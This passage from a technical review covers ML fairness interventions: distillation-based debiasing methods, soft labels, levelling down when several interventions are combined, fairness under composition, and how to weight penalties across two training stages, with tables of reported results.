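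| Model | HAM10000, women | HAM10000, men | PAPILA, women | PAPILA, men | PAPILA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.883 | 0.896 | 0.845 | 0.827 | 0.018 |
| Shared network after step 1 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.919 | 0.029 |
| Women's teacher | 0.959 | 0.930 | 0.952 | 0.890 | 0.062 |
| Men's teacher | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.984 | 0.081 |
| Student | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.951 | 0.986 | 0.035 |

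On PAPILA, distillation slightly widened the gap between women and men, from 0.029 to 0.035, but it improved the results for both. The ordinary model had the smallest gap because it performed poorly for everyone. For a diagnostic tool, the AUC of the worse-served group is more useful here than the gap, and it rose from 0.919 to 0.951.

The HAM10000 results suggest that specialisation is not the only cause of the improvement. The men's teacher raised the AUC for women from 0.928 to 0.948, although its last layer never trained on images of women, so retraining the last layer must help in itself. Masroor and colleagues don't include an ablation with a new last layer trained on everyone, without specialists, which would have shown how much.

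FairDi is the most similar of these methods to two-stage debiasing because it applies its fairness weighting in both the first and last steps. It avoids one of two-stage debiasing's problems, since later steps can't change the frozen features and so can't undo the fairness gained in them. The ablation doesn't test the weighting in only one of the two steps, so the results don't show whether using it twice helped.

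The student adds only about 500 trainable parameters to a network of 11 million. It is no smaller than its teachers, so FairDi uses distillation to improve fairness, not to compress the model. On HAM10000, training took about 40 minutes, compared with 18 for the weighted loss alone. The main practical limit is data. The experiments reduced every attribute to two groups, for instance combining Black and Asian patients as "non-White". A specialist for the smallest racial group in the liver-transplant study would have only 208 recipients to learn from.

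Teachers can also specialise by type of data. In *Toward Fair Graph Neural Networks Via Dual-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2024) work with networks of connected people, where a model normally combines each person's features with those of their neighbours. They train one teacher on only the features and the other on only the connections. This makes each teacher fairer but less accurate, so the student learns from both teachers while training on the complete data. The method, FairDTD, also adjusts the temperature for each person according to the confidence of the prediction.

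### Copying the teacher's last layer

The work on last-layer retraining suggests that much of a debiased model's advantage may lie in how its last layer uses the features. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, therefore copy that layer from a debiased teacher into the student, freeze it, and train the layers beneath it with

L = average of weight × ‖student's features − teacher's features‖²

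The method first trains a separate network in the ordinary way to find the training examples it gets wrong. These are mostly cases where the shortcut fails, such as a waterbird on land. They then count about 50 times as much as the other examples in training. If the student's features differ in size from the teacher's, a small extra layer converts them to the teacher's size.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs for the students. The researchers trained the teachers with Group DRO.

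| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 90.8% | 90.7% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Ordinary student | 33.8% | 44.1% | 57.5% | 14.1% |
| Distilled, half the loss on true labels | 67.9% | 62.0% | 69.1% | 46.2% |
| Distilled, no true labels | 84.9% | 84.4% | 74.0% | 51.0% |
| Copied last layer, equal weights | 71.4% | 89.0% | 74.0% | 64.1% |
| Copied last layer, extra weight on hard cases | 87.5% | 89.5% | 75.0% | 70.2% |

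The simplest improvement is to leave the true labels out of the loss, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points. In skewed data, the shortcut predicts most labels correctly, so training on those labels rewards the student for using it. Training on a debiased teacher's probabilities rewards it less. This only makes sense if the teacher is less biased than the data.

Lee and Lee's image results don't support their conclusion that copying the layer and giving hard cases more weight are both essential. With the extra weight but no copied layer, worst-group accuracy was 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, both within run-to-run variation of the full method. On Waterbirds, copying the layer without the extra weight did worse than ordinary distillation without true labels.

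The copied layer appears to help more on MultiNLI, but the comparison there is weak. The ordinary student averaged only 50.7% accuracy on a task with three possible answers, compared with 80.3% for the teacher. Poor training of the simpler students could explain part of the copied layer's apparent benefit.

More surprisingly, the method works without the original data. In one test, the student learned to match the teacher's features using only ImageNet photographs, then used the copied layer to classify birds or hair colour. Its accuracy on the worst group was 82.1% in Waterbirds and 80.6% in CelebA. If the result holds for other kinds of data, it might be useful to a hospital that can share a model but not its patients' records.

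The method requires an extra network to find the hard cases, sometimes an extra layer in the student, and a small validation set with labels for the spurious feature. The validation set is important for choosing the weight. With a weight of 5 instead of 50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 76.6%. The student also tended to do worst on the same group as the teacher, so any bias left in the teacher was likely to pass to the student.

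The liver-transplant model already does something similar by using the trees' leaf values to turn its student's output into a score. But those trees had not been debiased, and nothing gives extra weight to patients for whom the usual patterns fail.

### Training on one group at a time

Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *Distill and De-bias*, change the order in which a network sees different groups. The task is face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Heat maps suggested that existing networks look at different parts of the face in men and women, and in people with lighter and darker skin. The researchers suspected that this makes the networks less fair, so they trained a student to process every face in the way that works for the better-recognised group:

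1. Train a teacher on the group that networks recognise more accurately, such as men.
2. Start a student from the teacher's weights and train it only on the other group. The researchers call the result D&D.
3. Start a new student from the D&D network and train it on everyone, with the D&D network as its teacher. This is D&D++.

Both students use the loss

L = task loss + λ × (1 − cos(student's features, teacher's features))

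The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction, so the added term penalises a student for representing a face differently from its teacher.

The researchers also tested skipping the second step, going straight from a teacher trained on one group to a student trained on everyone. The table shows the share of matching pairs that each version of ArcFace, a widely used network, recognised. The match threshold allows one false match in 100,000 for the gender results and one in 10,000 for skin tone.

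| Training | Everyone (gender test) | Men | Women | Everyone (skin-tone test) | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.9% | 88.4% | 84.1% | 91.4% | 91.2% | 88.3% |
| Steps 1 and 3 | 77.8% | 75.8% | 78.0% | 87.7% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Steps 1 and 2 (D&D) | 75.9% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 85.5% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| All three (D&D++) | 82.5% | 80.3% | 80.0% | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

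The final step, training on both groups, mainly recovers accuracy, which makes sense because neither earlier network had trained on both. It raised overall recognition by 6.6 points in the gender test and 2.7 in the skin-tone test, and also narrowed the gaps. Including the second step raised overall recognition by 4.7 points and narrowed the gap by about two points in the gender test, but made little difference in the skin-tone test.

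With a different network, Crystalface, the final step allowed some of the skin-tone bias to return. At the strictest of three thresholds, D&D removed 71% of the gap between skin tones and D&D++ removed 66%. The figures were 95% and 75% at the middle threshold, and 83% and 33% at the loosest. Dhar and colleagues report a score that subtracts the proportional fall in recognition from the proportional fall in the gap, so these figures add the fall in recognition back. The results show that a network can lose some of the fairness it gained earlier, even when the later loss keeps it close to a fairer teacher.

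The experiments don't include a final step without the distillation term, so they can't show how much fairness that term preserved. The full sequence also gets an extra round of training, which may explain part of its higher accuracy.

The bigger concern is that D&D++ almost closed the gender gap by making the network worse for everyone. It recognised 80.0% of the matching pairs of women, down from 84.1% with ordinary training. The loss was smaller at a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000, where recognition of women fell from 92.8% to 91.8%. Someone locked out of a phone or held up at a border doesn't benefit from the other group faring equally badly. On PAPILA, by contrast, FairDi had a slightly wider gap but better results for both groups.

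### Softer targets without group labels

Developers often don't know which group each person in the training data belongs to. In *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation* (2022), Chai, Jang and Wang proposed replacing the yes/no labels with a large teacher's probabilities, without using group labels. They let the teacher overfit its training data, then train a smaller student with the usual distillation loss, where α is the weight on the teacher's probabilities. The table compares this student with one of the same size trained only on the true labels. The gap is in equalized odds, and the figures are averages over five runs.

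| Task and sensitive attribute | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Gap, true labels | Gap, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (Compas), race | 64.1% | 63.5% | 38.3% | 21.3% |
| Reoffending (Compas), sex | 64.1% | 63.4% | 20.3% | 14.3% |
| Income (new Adult), race | 85.4% | 84.6% | 14.4% | 10.3% |
| Income (new Adult), gender | 85.4% | 84.6% | 18.8% | 12.2% |
| Attractiveness (CelebA), gender | 81.7% | 80.9% | 26.4% | 11.4% |
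| Gender (CelebA), age | 90.4% | 89.2% | 17.3% | 10.1% |

The equalized odds gap fell by between 28% and 57%, while accuracy dropped by about one point. The difference in positive predictions between groups fell less, by between 11% and 27%. Two other methods that don't use group labels, both designed to protect the worst-off examples, reduced the equalized odds gap less and lost more accuracy.

Chai and colleagues explain the improvement as a form of reweighting. They show that softening a label changes an example's loss by

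α × (y − ŷ) × (z₁ − z₀)

Here y is the true label, ŷ is the teacher's probability of a positive outcome, and z₁ − z₀ is the student's score in favour of that outcome. Suppose y is 1, ŷ is 0.7 and α is 0.5. If the student is right, with a score of 2, its loss rises from 0.13 to 0.43. If it is wrong, with a score of −2, its loss falls from 2.13 to 1.83. They infer that training concentrates on difficult examples that the student gets right.

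But training follows the slope of the loss, not its size. The slope with respect to the student's score is the student's prediction minus the label. In the first case, the student predicts 0.88, so the true label of 1 gives a slope of −0.12 and pushes the student to become more confident. The softened label of 0.85 gives a slope of +0.03 and pushes the student to become slightly less confident. Softening the label therefore mainly stops the student from becoming overconfident on such examples.

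There is better evidence that the labels must reflect how clear-cut each case is. The new version of Adult records exact incomes, so the researchers could soften the labels without a teacher, giving people near the $50,000 threshold labels near 0.5. This cut the equalized odds gap from 16.7% to 12.4% for gender and from 13.2% to 10.1% for race, with almost no change in accuracy. Random soft labels cut the gender gap only to 15.6% and left the race gap unchanged.

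The comparison between students and teachers is less reliable. The paper reports 84.4% accuracy for the Compas teacher, while the students and most models in other studies reach about 65%. The teacher's accuracy was probably measured on its training data, so the claim that these teachers were less fair than their students needs a separate test.

Soft labels also give developers no direct control over which gap shrinks or by how much. Chai and colleagues prove that the loss is an upper bound on the equalized odds gap, but the loss can't reach zero with soft labels, so the bound doesn't guarantee a small gap. Developers still need group labels in the test data to check whether the method worked.

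#### A different temperature for each example

A newer proposal adjusts how soft each target is. Satyam Kumar and Saurabh Jha describe it in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. When distilling BERT into DistilBERT to detect hate speech, they multiply the temperature by 1.2 for tweets labelled as hateful and leave it unchanged for the rest, on the theory that softer targets pass on less of the teacher's bias.

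The change is small. If the usual temperature were 4, a target of 68% would become 65%. More importantly, the change depends on whether a tweet is hateful, not on who wrote it or whom it mentions. The paper reports no gap between groups, so its claim of greater fairness has no direct support. It also claims an advantage of 3 to 5% over ordinary temperature scaling without giving results for that baseline. The student found 74.6% of the hateful tweets, compared with 85.7% for the teacher.

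### What is available for language models?

Most of these methods come from image classification, and recent work on language models has tested few alternatives. The student's fairness depends a lot on how developers debias the teacher. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, results from two of the debiasing methods varied a lot with model size and random seed, so a team that distils a debiased language model only once may get an unrepresentative student. Distilled students were also more confident than models of the same size trained alone. If overconfidence is part of the problem, it would be useful to check the student's confidence on unusual examples.

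Shubham and colleagues leave distillation alone and repair the finished student. Their update is

new parameters = old parameters − β × (G + λI)⁻¹ × gradient of the preference loss

G estimates how strongly changing each parameter would alter the model's outputs on a substitute dataset. Suppose two parameters are equally useful for teaching the preferred behaviour, but G is 9 for one and 1 for the other. With λ = 1, the update divides the first parameter's change by 10 and the second's by 2, so the more disruptive parameter moves only a fifth as far. Of the two substitute datasets tested, one generally gave larger improvements in truthfulness and ethics, while the other gave slightly smaller changes in general language performance.

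### Which methods intervene more than once?

Feature matching and soft labels build fairness into the single round of training that produces the final model, instead of adding a second intervention. No later stage follows that could undo the improvement. In principle, the liver-transplant model could be trained the same way, by combining the distillation loss, the task loss and one penalty on the final prediction.

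FairDi, Lee and Lee's method with the copied last layer, and D&D++ all intervene more than once. FairDi weights the loss for fairness in two steps, and D&D++ distills twice. Lee and Lee start from a debiased teacher, then give hard cases more weight while the student learns. Their results allow the clearest comparison between one intervention and two, because they include students given each treatment alone. The table again shows accuracy on the worst group, for students without the copied layer.

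| Treatment | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.8% | 44.1% |
| Extra weight on hard cases, no teacher | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Debiased teacher, equal weights | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| Both | 86.3% | 89.1% |

The debiased teacher alone raised worst-group accuracy by 51 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. The extra weight added another 1.4 and 4.7 points. The added gain on Waterbirds is close to the variation between runs, but the one on CelebA is probably real. These students learned to avoid shortcuts, so the figures don't show how much a second fairness penalty would narrow a gap between demographic groups.

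## Do several fairness interventions add up or interfere?

A second fairness intervention often narrows the gaps between groups a little further, but not reliably, and it can increase errors for everyone. The result depends more on which methods a developer combines than on how many. On standard tabular datasets, two interventions beat one slightly more often than not, and a third added nothing on average. On clinical data, many combinations widened the gaps.

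### Fifty combinations on four datasets

Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested nine interventions from all three families:

- Two change the data. Optimized pre-processing alters records while limiting the distortion, and the disparate impact remover edits features so that they no longer reveal a person's group.
- Four change the training. They are Prejudice Remover, exponentiated gradient, grid search and GerryFair, which trains a classifier against an auditor that looks for unfairly treated subgroups.
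- Three change the outputs. Reject option classification changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Equalized odds post-processing flips some predictions at random to equalise error rates, and a calibrated version pursues a looser form of the same goal.

Ghai and colleagues tested 60 set-ups, made up of an untreated model, the nine single methods, 26 pairs and 24 triples. Each pair or triple used at most one method from each family. They ran the set-ups with logistic regression and default settings on Adult, Compas, German Credit and a bank marketing dataset, using three random splits of each.

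The researchers grouped the results by number of interventions, averaged each of nine fairness measures within each group, and compared the averages on each dataset, making 36 comparisons. One intervention did better than two in 44% of them, and three did better than two in only half. These percentages don't show how large the differences were. The share of group gaps below one percentage point rose from 2% with no intervention to 12% with three, so most gaps were still at least one point.

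Performance fell more consistently. Three interventions had worse accuracy or F1 than two in six comparisons out of only eight (two measures on four datasets). F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

Part of this decline may come from one method rather than from the number of interventions. GerryFair appears in nine of the ten set-ups with the lowest F1. It makes up 11% of the single interventions, 19% of the pairs and 25% of the triples, so it lowers the average more as the number of interventions rises. A developer who avoided GerryFair might lose less performance by adding an intervention.

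Ghai and colleagues also argue that combining interventions makes it easier to achieve both high fairness and a high F1. The correlation between F1 and the demographic parity gap fell from 0.68 with no intervention to −0.06 with three. But the 0.68 comes from only 12 results, three from each dataset, so it probably reflects differences between the datasets more than a trade-off that extra interventions could reduce.

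### How a narrower gap can leave people worse off

When the number of interventions rose from zero to three, average F1 fell from 69% to 61% for the privileged group and from 63% to 49% for the unprivileged group. The F1 gap between the groups doubled from 6 points to 12, even as other gaps narrowed. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in both groups.

One reason is that the interventions increased the number of favourable predictions for the unprivileged group, including wrong ones. The share of that group with a favourable prediction rose from 34% to 44%. The gap in this share between the groups fell from 12 points with no intervention to 5 with two.

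A gap measure doesn't show whether a group gained or lost. Suppose a model misses 30% of high-earning men and 40% of high-earning women. If an intervention raises those rates to 45% and 47%, the gap shrinks from ten points to two, although the model now misses more people in both groups.

On the Adult data, 13 interventions narrowed the gap in false negative rates between men and women, but 10 of them raised the rate for at least one sex. Five of those 10 raised the rate for men and lowered it for women, so women still benefited. The other five didn't lower the rate for women. The remaining three interventions lowered the rate for both sexes.

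Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to levelling down, which means making groups equal by making some worse off without helping anyone. They accept that helping one group may sometimes make another worse off. In cancer screening, for example, levelling down means missing cancers that the original model would have found, just to make the detection rates match.

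Correcting outputs for equalized odds is especially prone to this. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that no such correction can give every group better error rates than the model can achieve for the group it predicts worst. The easiest way to match the rates is therefore to make predictions worse for the other groups. The same paper found that when a method narrowed a gap by race or sex by at least one percentage point, in 70% of cases it also widened the gap between subgroups defined by both race and sex or lowered accuracy for the worst-served of those subgroups.

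Levelling down also occurs outside benchmarks. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers adverts so that the audience would better match the eligible population. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the disparities measured under the settlement but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities.

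#### When the labels are themselves unfair

Ghai and colleagues also set out the opposing view. If the labels reflect past injustice, a model scores higher on accuracy and F1 by reproducing that injustice, so a drop in either may be no real loss. For example, a hiring model trained on a biased manager's decisions should not reproduce all of them. On this view, interventions should bring the groups' rates of favourable outcomes closer together, and extra errors for the privileged group are an acceptable trade-off.

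The argument is strongest when the label records someone's judgement, such as a decision to hire or arrest. It is weaker when the label records an outcome such as liver graft failure, because even though unequal care can affect that outcome, predicting it wrongly doesn't prevent it. Even where the labels are suspect, the argument gives little support to interventions that narrow a gap without helping the disadvantaged group.

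Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum level of performance for every group instead of equal performance. In the example above, the rule could be that the model may miss no more than 35% of high earners in either group. The model would then have to improve for women, and the levelled-down version would not meet the requirement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the goal of equality but adding a floor for each group, based on how well off that group would be without any fairness requirement.

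### Does compatibility matter more than number?

In the experiments of Ghai and colleagues, two combinations of three interventions both start with optimized pre-processing and GerryFair and differ only in the last step. The one that ends with reject option classification is among the ten best more often than any other, while the one that ends with equalized odds post-processing is among the ten worst more often than any other. The table gives their ranks among the 60 set-ups, where 1 is best.

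| Measure | Ending with reject option | Ending with equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Similar people get the same prediction | 1 | 60 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 2 | 5 |
| Gap in favourable predictions | 5 | 1 |
| Gap in false negative rate | 6 | 1 |
| Gap in accuracy | 57 | 11–50 |
| Gap in share of positive predictions that are wrong | 11–50 | 59 |
| Accuracy | 11–50 | 56 |
| F1 | 11–50 | 52 |

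Changing one method matters more here than adding one. But the supposedly bad combination had the smallest gaps in favourable predictions and false negative rates, so it is a poor choice only for someone who cares about the other measures.

The swap is also imperfect evidence of incompatibility. Equalized odds post-processing flips predictions at random, so similar people will inevitably get different results. It ranked 56th on that measure even when used alone, and it appears in nine of the ten worst set-ups. The low rank therefore comes mostly from the post-processing itself rather than from incompatibility with GerryFair.

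Other results show interventions interacting in ways that the number of steps would not predict. The disparate impact remover followed by reject option classification ranked 59th for accuracy. Inserting exponentiated gradient between them moved the combination up to 4th for accuracy and 1st for F1, whereas inserting Prejudice Remover in the same place left it at 58th for accuracy.

### When a second step overshoots

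The size of the gap that remains after the first step also affects whether another step helps. In *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Nagireddy, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran nine combinations on seven tabular datasets and measured fairness after every step using the disparate impact ratio. This is the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the privileged group's. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a ratio above 1 means the predictions favour the unprivileged group.

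Their results for boosted trees fall into three patterns:

- The untreated ratio was below 0.6, and changing the data left it below 0.8. Adding a fairness method during training didn't help, but reject option classification improved the ratio every time.
- The untreated ratio was below 0.6, and changing the data brought it close to 1. Another step often pushed it well past 1, which left the model unfair to the privileged group.
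- The untreated ratio was above 0.6. Changing the data was usually enough, and another step typically had little effect.

Combinations that left the data unchanged had less predictable effects. Applying reject option classification after grid search improved fairness on German Credit, Adult and a mortgage dataset, but overcorrected badly on the bank marketing data and on a dataset about bank accounts in Africa.

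A later step can easily overshoot if it corrects for the original gap instead of the remaining one. Suppose a model gives favourable predictions to 20% of one group and 40% of another, and a change to the data brings both rates to 30%. If the next step still raises the first group's rate by five points and lowers the second's by five, the rates become 35% and 25%, and the ratio between them rises from 1 to 1.4.

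The steps also need compatible targets. Nagireddy and colleagues advise that if reject option classification is tuned for a disparate impact ratio of 1, the grid search before it should use a demographic parity constraint, not equalized odds. Otherwise the later step could undo the earlier one's gains, because the two targets conflict when outcome rates differ between groups.

Adding interventions also made the model's predictions harder to explain reliably, a drawback that accuracy figures don't measure. A standard tool estimated which features had driven individual predictions, and those features were then removed to see whether performance fell accordingly. The estimates matched the change in performance less closely as more interventions were added. A hospital that needs to explain a model's predictions to patients may therefore have a reason to prefer a single intervention.

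### Tests on health data

Combining fairness interventions has less support in recent clinical studies than in the older benchmarks. In *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues (2025) used 376,357 records from a healthcare organisation in Ireland to predict which members would be dissatisfied. They tested every combination of the disparate impact remover, exponentiated gradient with boosted trees, and equalized odds post-processing. They compared nine groups, defined by race, gender and age, with white men aged 65 or over.

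The table summarises the groups' disparate impact ratios. The middle column is the average distance from 1, with all nine groups counted equally.

| Interventions | Average distance from parity | Lowest ratio in any group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Data | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Training | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Outputs | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Data and training | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Training and outputs | 0.05 | 0.98 |
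| Data and outputs | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.11 | 0.78 |

These figures don't support Kennedy and colleagues' conclusion that interventions at several stages outperform single ones. The fairness method used in training produced almost all the improvement. Correcting the outputs afterwards helped only slightly, and even that gain may not be real, because those models had a separate, smaller test set. Changing the data before training roughly doubled the average distance from parity. For Asian men aged 65 or over, it lowered the ratio from 0.99 to 0.79.

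One possible explanation is that the disparate impact remover strips out information about group membership that the training method needs. Lohaus and colleagues found that networks trained with a fairness penalty used such information to close a parity gap.

*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) compared single methods with combinations on synthetic and real data. On the synthetic data, combinations reduced the equalized odds difference (EOD) by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.018 for single methods. Combinations also reduced AUC by about nine times as much (0.0125 compared with 0.0014). These datasets favour intervention, because the researchers built each one around a type of bias that a particular method targets.

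The real task was predicting strokes within two years among 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat. Both approaches usually failed, and the combinations did more harm.

| Result | Single methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced EOD | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Runs that reduced demographic parity difference (DPD) | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Average change in EOD | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Average change in DPD | +0.061 | +0.159 |
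| Average change in AUC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

The test was demanding because the training and test patients came from different US states and years. Black patients made up 9% of the training group and 28% of the test group, and the stroke rate was twice as high in the test group. A correction fitted to one population may not suit another, and combining several could compound the error.

Souligne and colleagues highlight some combinations that did well. For a random forest, reweighting the data and then training on samples balanced by group cut the DPD from 0.032 to 0.012, but balanced sampling alone gave the same DPD, so reweighting added nothing on that measure. The pair also cut the EOD from 0.063 to 0.014, but this improvement is hard to trust. The test set has about 350 strokes, perhaps 100 of them in Black patients. With about 50 strokes each among Black men and Black women, a true positive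 rate of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.065, larger than the whole improvement. Picking the best of many combinations on the same test data makes a lucky result even more likely.

Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare*, reached a similar conclusion on three other tasks. Adversarial training improved fairness most for breast cancer diagnosis, reweighting for stroke prediction, and reject option classification for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Combining stages didn't consistently improve on these single methods.

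### What if one intervention is already close to the best possible?

A second intervention can add little if the first already achieves nearly the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, tested this with two methods derived from the same theory. One changes the penalty for each kind of error during training, and the other adjusts the trained model's probabilities. With enough data and good estimates, both should approach the same optimum.

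They then combined the two, training with the fairness method until the gap fell below a set level and then switching to the output correction. For example, one version switched when the demographic parity gap reached 0.1, and another when it reached 0.05. On data about exam results and incomes, the combination occasionally did slightly better than either method alone, but its results usually fell between the two.

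This design replaces part of one intervention with another instead of applying both in full, so an intermediate result is unsurprising. The result still counts against the idea that intervening at two points is inherently better, and it fits Cruz and Hardt's finding that adjusting the cut-offs of one accurate model matched a wide range of fairness methods on tabular data.

### Why fair parts needn't make a fair whole

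Mathematically, too, fairness in each part of a system doesn't guarantee fairness overall. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies systems that combine several classifiers' decisions. In one of its examples, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of a favourable decision. In group A, half the people have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance. The average is 75% in both groups, so a single decision satisfies parity.

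If everyone applies twice, the chance of succeeding at least once in group B is 1 − 0.25² = 93.75%. In group A, half the people still have a 100% chance and the rest have 1 − 0.5² = 75%, for an average of 87.5%. Each decision satisfies parity, but together they produce a gap of 6.25 points because the two groups have the same average chance per decision but different spreads of individual chances.

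Competition between systems can have a similar effect. Suppose a job advertiser has a 50% chance of bidding to reach each of two equally qualified people, but a grocery advertiser outbids it whenever both bid. If the grocery advertiser bids for the first person 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, the first sees the job advert 10% of the time and the second 40%, even though the job advertiser treated them identically. Dwork and Ilvento also showed that components that look unfair on their own can form a fair system, so testing components separately can either miss unfairness in the whole system or suggest unfairness that isn't there.

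*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) contrasts fairness with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about how much a system reveals about any individual. That guarantee weakens gradually as systems are combined, so engineers can design the parts separately and still know something about the privacy of the whole. Common definitions of fairness offer no such guarantee for combined systems.

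The liver-transplant model can have the same problem, even though its parts are branches of one network and not separate decisions. Its distillation penalty compares average raw scores, but groups with equal average scores can have different average probabilities. Suppose everyone in one group has a combined score of −1, while half of another group scores 1 and half scores −3. Both groups average −1, but their average predictions are 0.27 and 0.39. Even if distillation removed every gap in average scores and end-to-end training did not change those scores, the final predictions could still differ between groups.

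### How far these results apply to two training penalties

None of these experiments applied two training penalties in succession, and combining different families of methods causes somewhat different problems from those that arise in two-stage debiasing.

Overshooting should be less of a risk with two penalties. A penalty on a squared gap has zero gradient when the gap is zero, so an end-to-end penalty should not push a model past parity if an earlier penalty has already brought it there. The two penalties can still conflict, particularly if one stage penalises differences in average predictions and the other penalises differences in error rates.

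A distillation penalty is at greater risk of fading, because end-to-end training can undo it. A correction to the outputs comes last, and a change to the data stays in place throughout training, so experiments that combine these families of interventions can't measure that loss. Even good results from them are weak evidence of how much of an early penalty's benefit would reach the final model.

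## How should penalties be set and tested across two stages?

Both penalties should target the same measure of fairness. Their weights need to be tuned separately, because the same weight can have very different effects in the two stages. To learn whether two penalties work better than one, a team has to train four versions of the model: one with no penalty, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

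### What should each stage penalise?

People usually judge a final model by its yes/no decisions, but training needs a smoother output. As a compromise, *fairret* describes replacing the usual probability σ(s), where s is the raw score, with σ(a × s). A score of 0.5 gives 0.62 when a = 1 and 0.99 when a = 10, which is much closer to a yes (1). But a large a also makes the slope almost vanish away from the cut-off. At a score of 1, the slope falls from 0.20 to 0.0005, so the penalty can hardly change that person's prediction.

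The distillation stage in the liver-transplant model penalises the gap between groups' raw scores. Halving every score halves this gap and cuts the penalty to a quarter, without changing how the model ranks patients. End-to-end training can then double w₁, the weight on those scores, and restore the whole gap. The distillation loss limits this shrinkage because the student has to match the trees, but a heavy penalty could outweigh it. If the gap were divided by the standard deviation of the scores, shrinking them would no longer lower the penalty. *fairret* similarly divides each group's rate by the overall rate.

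If the first stage passes on hundreds of features instead of one score, equal average scores are weak evidence of what the next stage can learn from those features. A distance between the groups' feature distributions is then a better target for the penalty.

#### When the stages have different goals

Suppose 45% of group A and 33% of group B have the outcome, and the distillation penalty has made the groups' rates of positive predictions equal. The end-to-end penalty targets equalized odds instead, and pushes both groups towards a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Because the outcome rates differ, equal error rates bring back a gap in positive predictions of (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.45 − 0.33) = 0.072, or about seven percentage points. An experiment would seem to show that the distillation penalty did nothing for demographic parity, when the mismatch between the two penalties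 caused the gap.

#### Which groups to compare

The stages should also compare the same groups in the same way. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) compare each group with the average of all groups. They note that comparing every pair is simpler to write down but produces many more terms.

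| Comparison | Terms with seven groups | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority against everyone | 1 | Opposite gaps in two minorities can cancel out |
| Each group against the average | 7 | Needs an estimate for every group |
| Every pair | 21 | Each small group adds noise to six terms |
| Largest gap only | 1 | Often follows the group with the noisiest estimate |

*fairret* includes a smooth version of the last option. It calculates v, each group's relative distance from the overall rate, and takes log(Σ exp(v)) − log(number of groups). In the earlier example, the majority and one minority have an average prediction of 0.4, while two other minorities have averages of 0.1 and 0.7. The liver study's penalty is zero for these averages. The relative distances are 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.75, so the smooth maximum is 0.44, and training can act to reduce the gap.

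### Why the two weights are not comparable

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) states that a penalty weight "has no meaning on its own". The weight only sets how important one quantity is relative to another, and the two may have different units. In the liver-transplant model, both quantities change between the stages.

The penalty changes between stages because the first uses raw scores and the second uses probabilities. Near a prediction of 0.5, a gap of 0.4 in raw scores is a gap of about 0.1 in probabilities. The squared gap is therefore 0.16 in the first stage and about 0.01 in the second.

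The task loss also changes between stages, measuring errors in copying the trees in one and errors in predicting graft failure in the other. In Ding and colleagues' formulas, the task loss is a sum over patients, while the penalty is a single term for the whole batch, so a larger batch makes the penalty smaller relative to the task loss. The table uses invented numbers and a weight of 10 throughout.

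| | Distillation, batch of 256 | End-to-end, batch of 256 | End-to-end, batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss per patient | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Task loss for the batch | 25.6 | 128 | 512 |
| Squared gap | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Weighted penalty | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Penalty as a share of task loss | 6.3% | 0.08% | 0.02% |

With the same weight and batch size, the penalty's share is 80 times as large in distillation as in end-to-end training. To match it, the end-to-end weight would need to be 800 with batches of 256 and 3,200 with batches of 1,024. These shares are only a rough guide because training follows the gradients of the two terms, not their values. Comparing the lengths of those gradients would be more accurate.

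Averaging the task loss over the batch removes the effect of batch size, though not the other differences. Many software libraries average by default, so a paper's formula may not match its code. Ding and colleagues don't report their batch size, so even if they had published their weights, nobody could tell how strong the penalties were.

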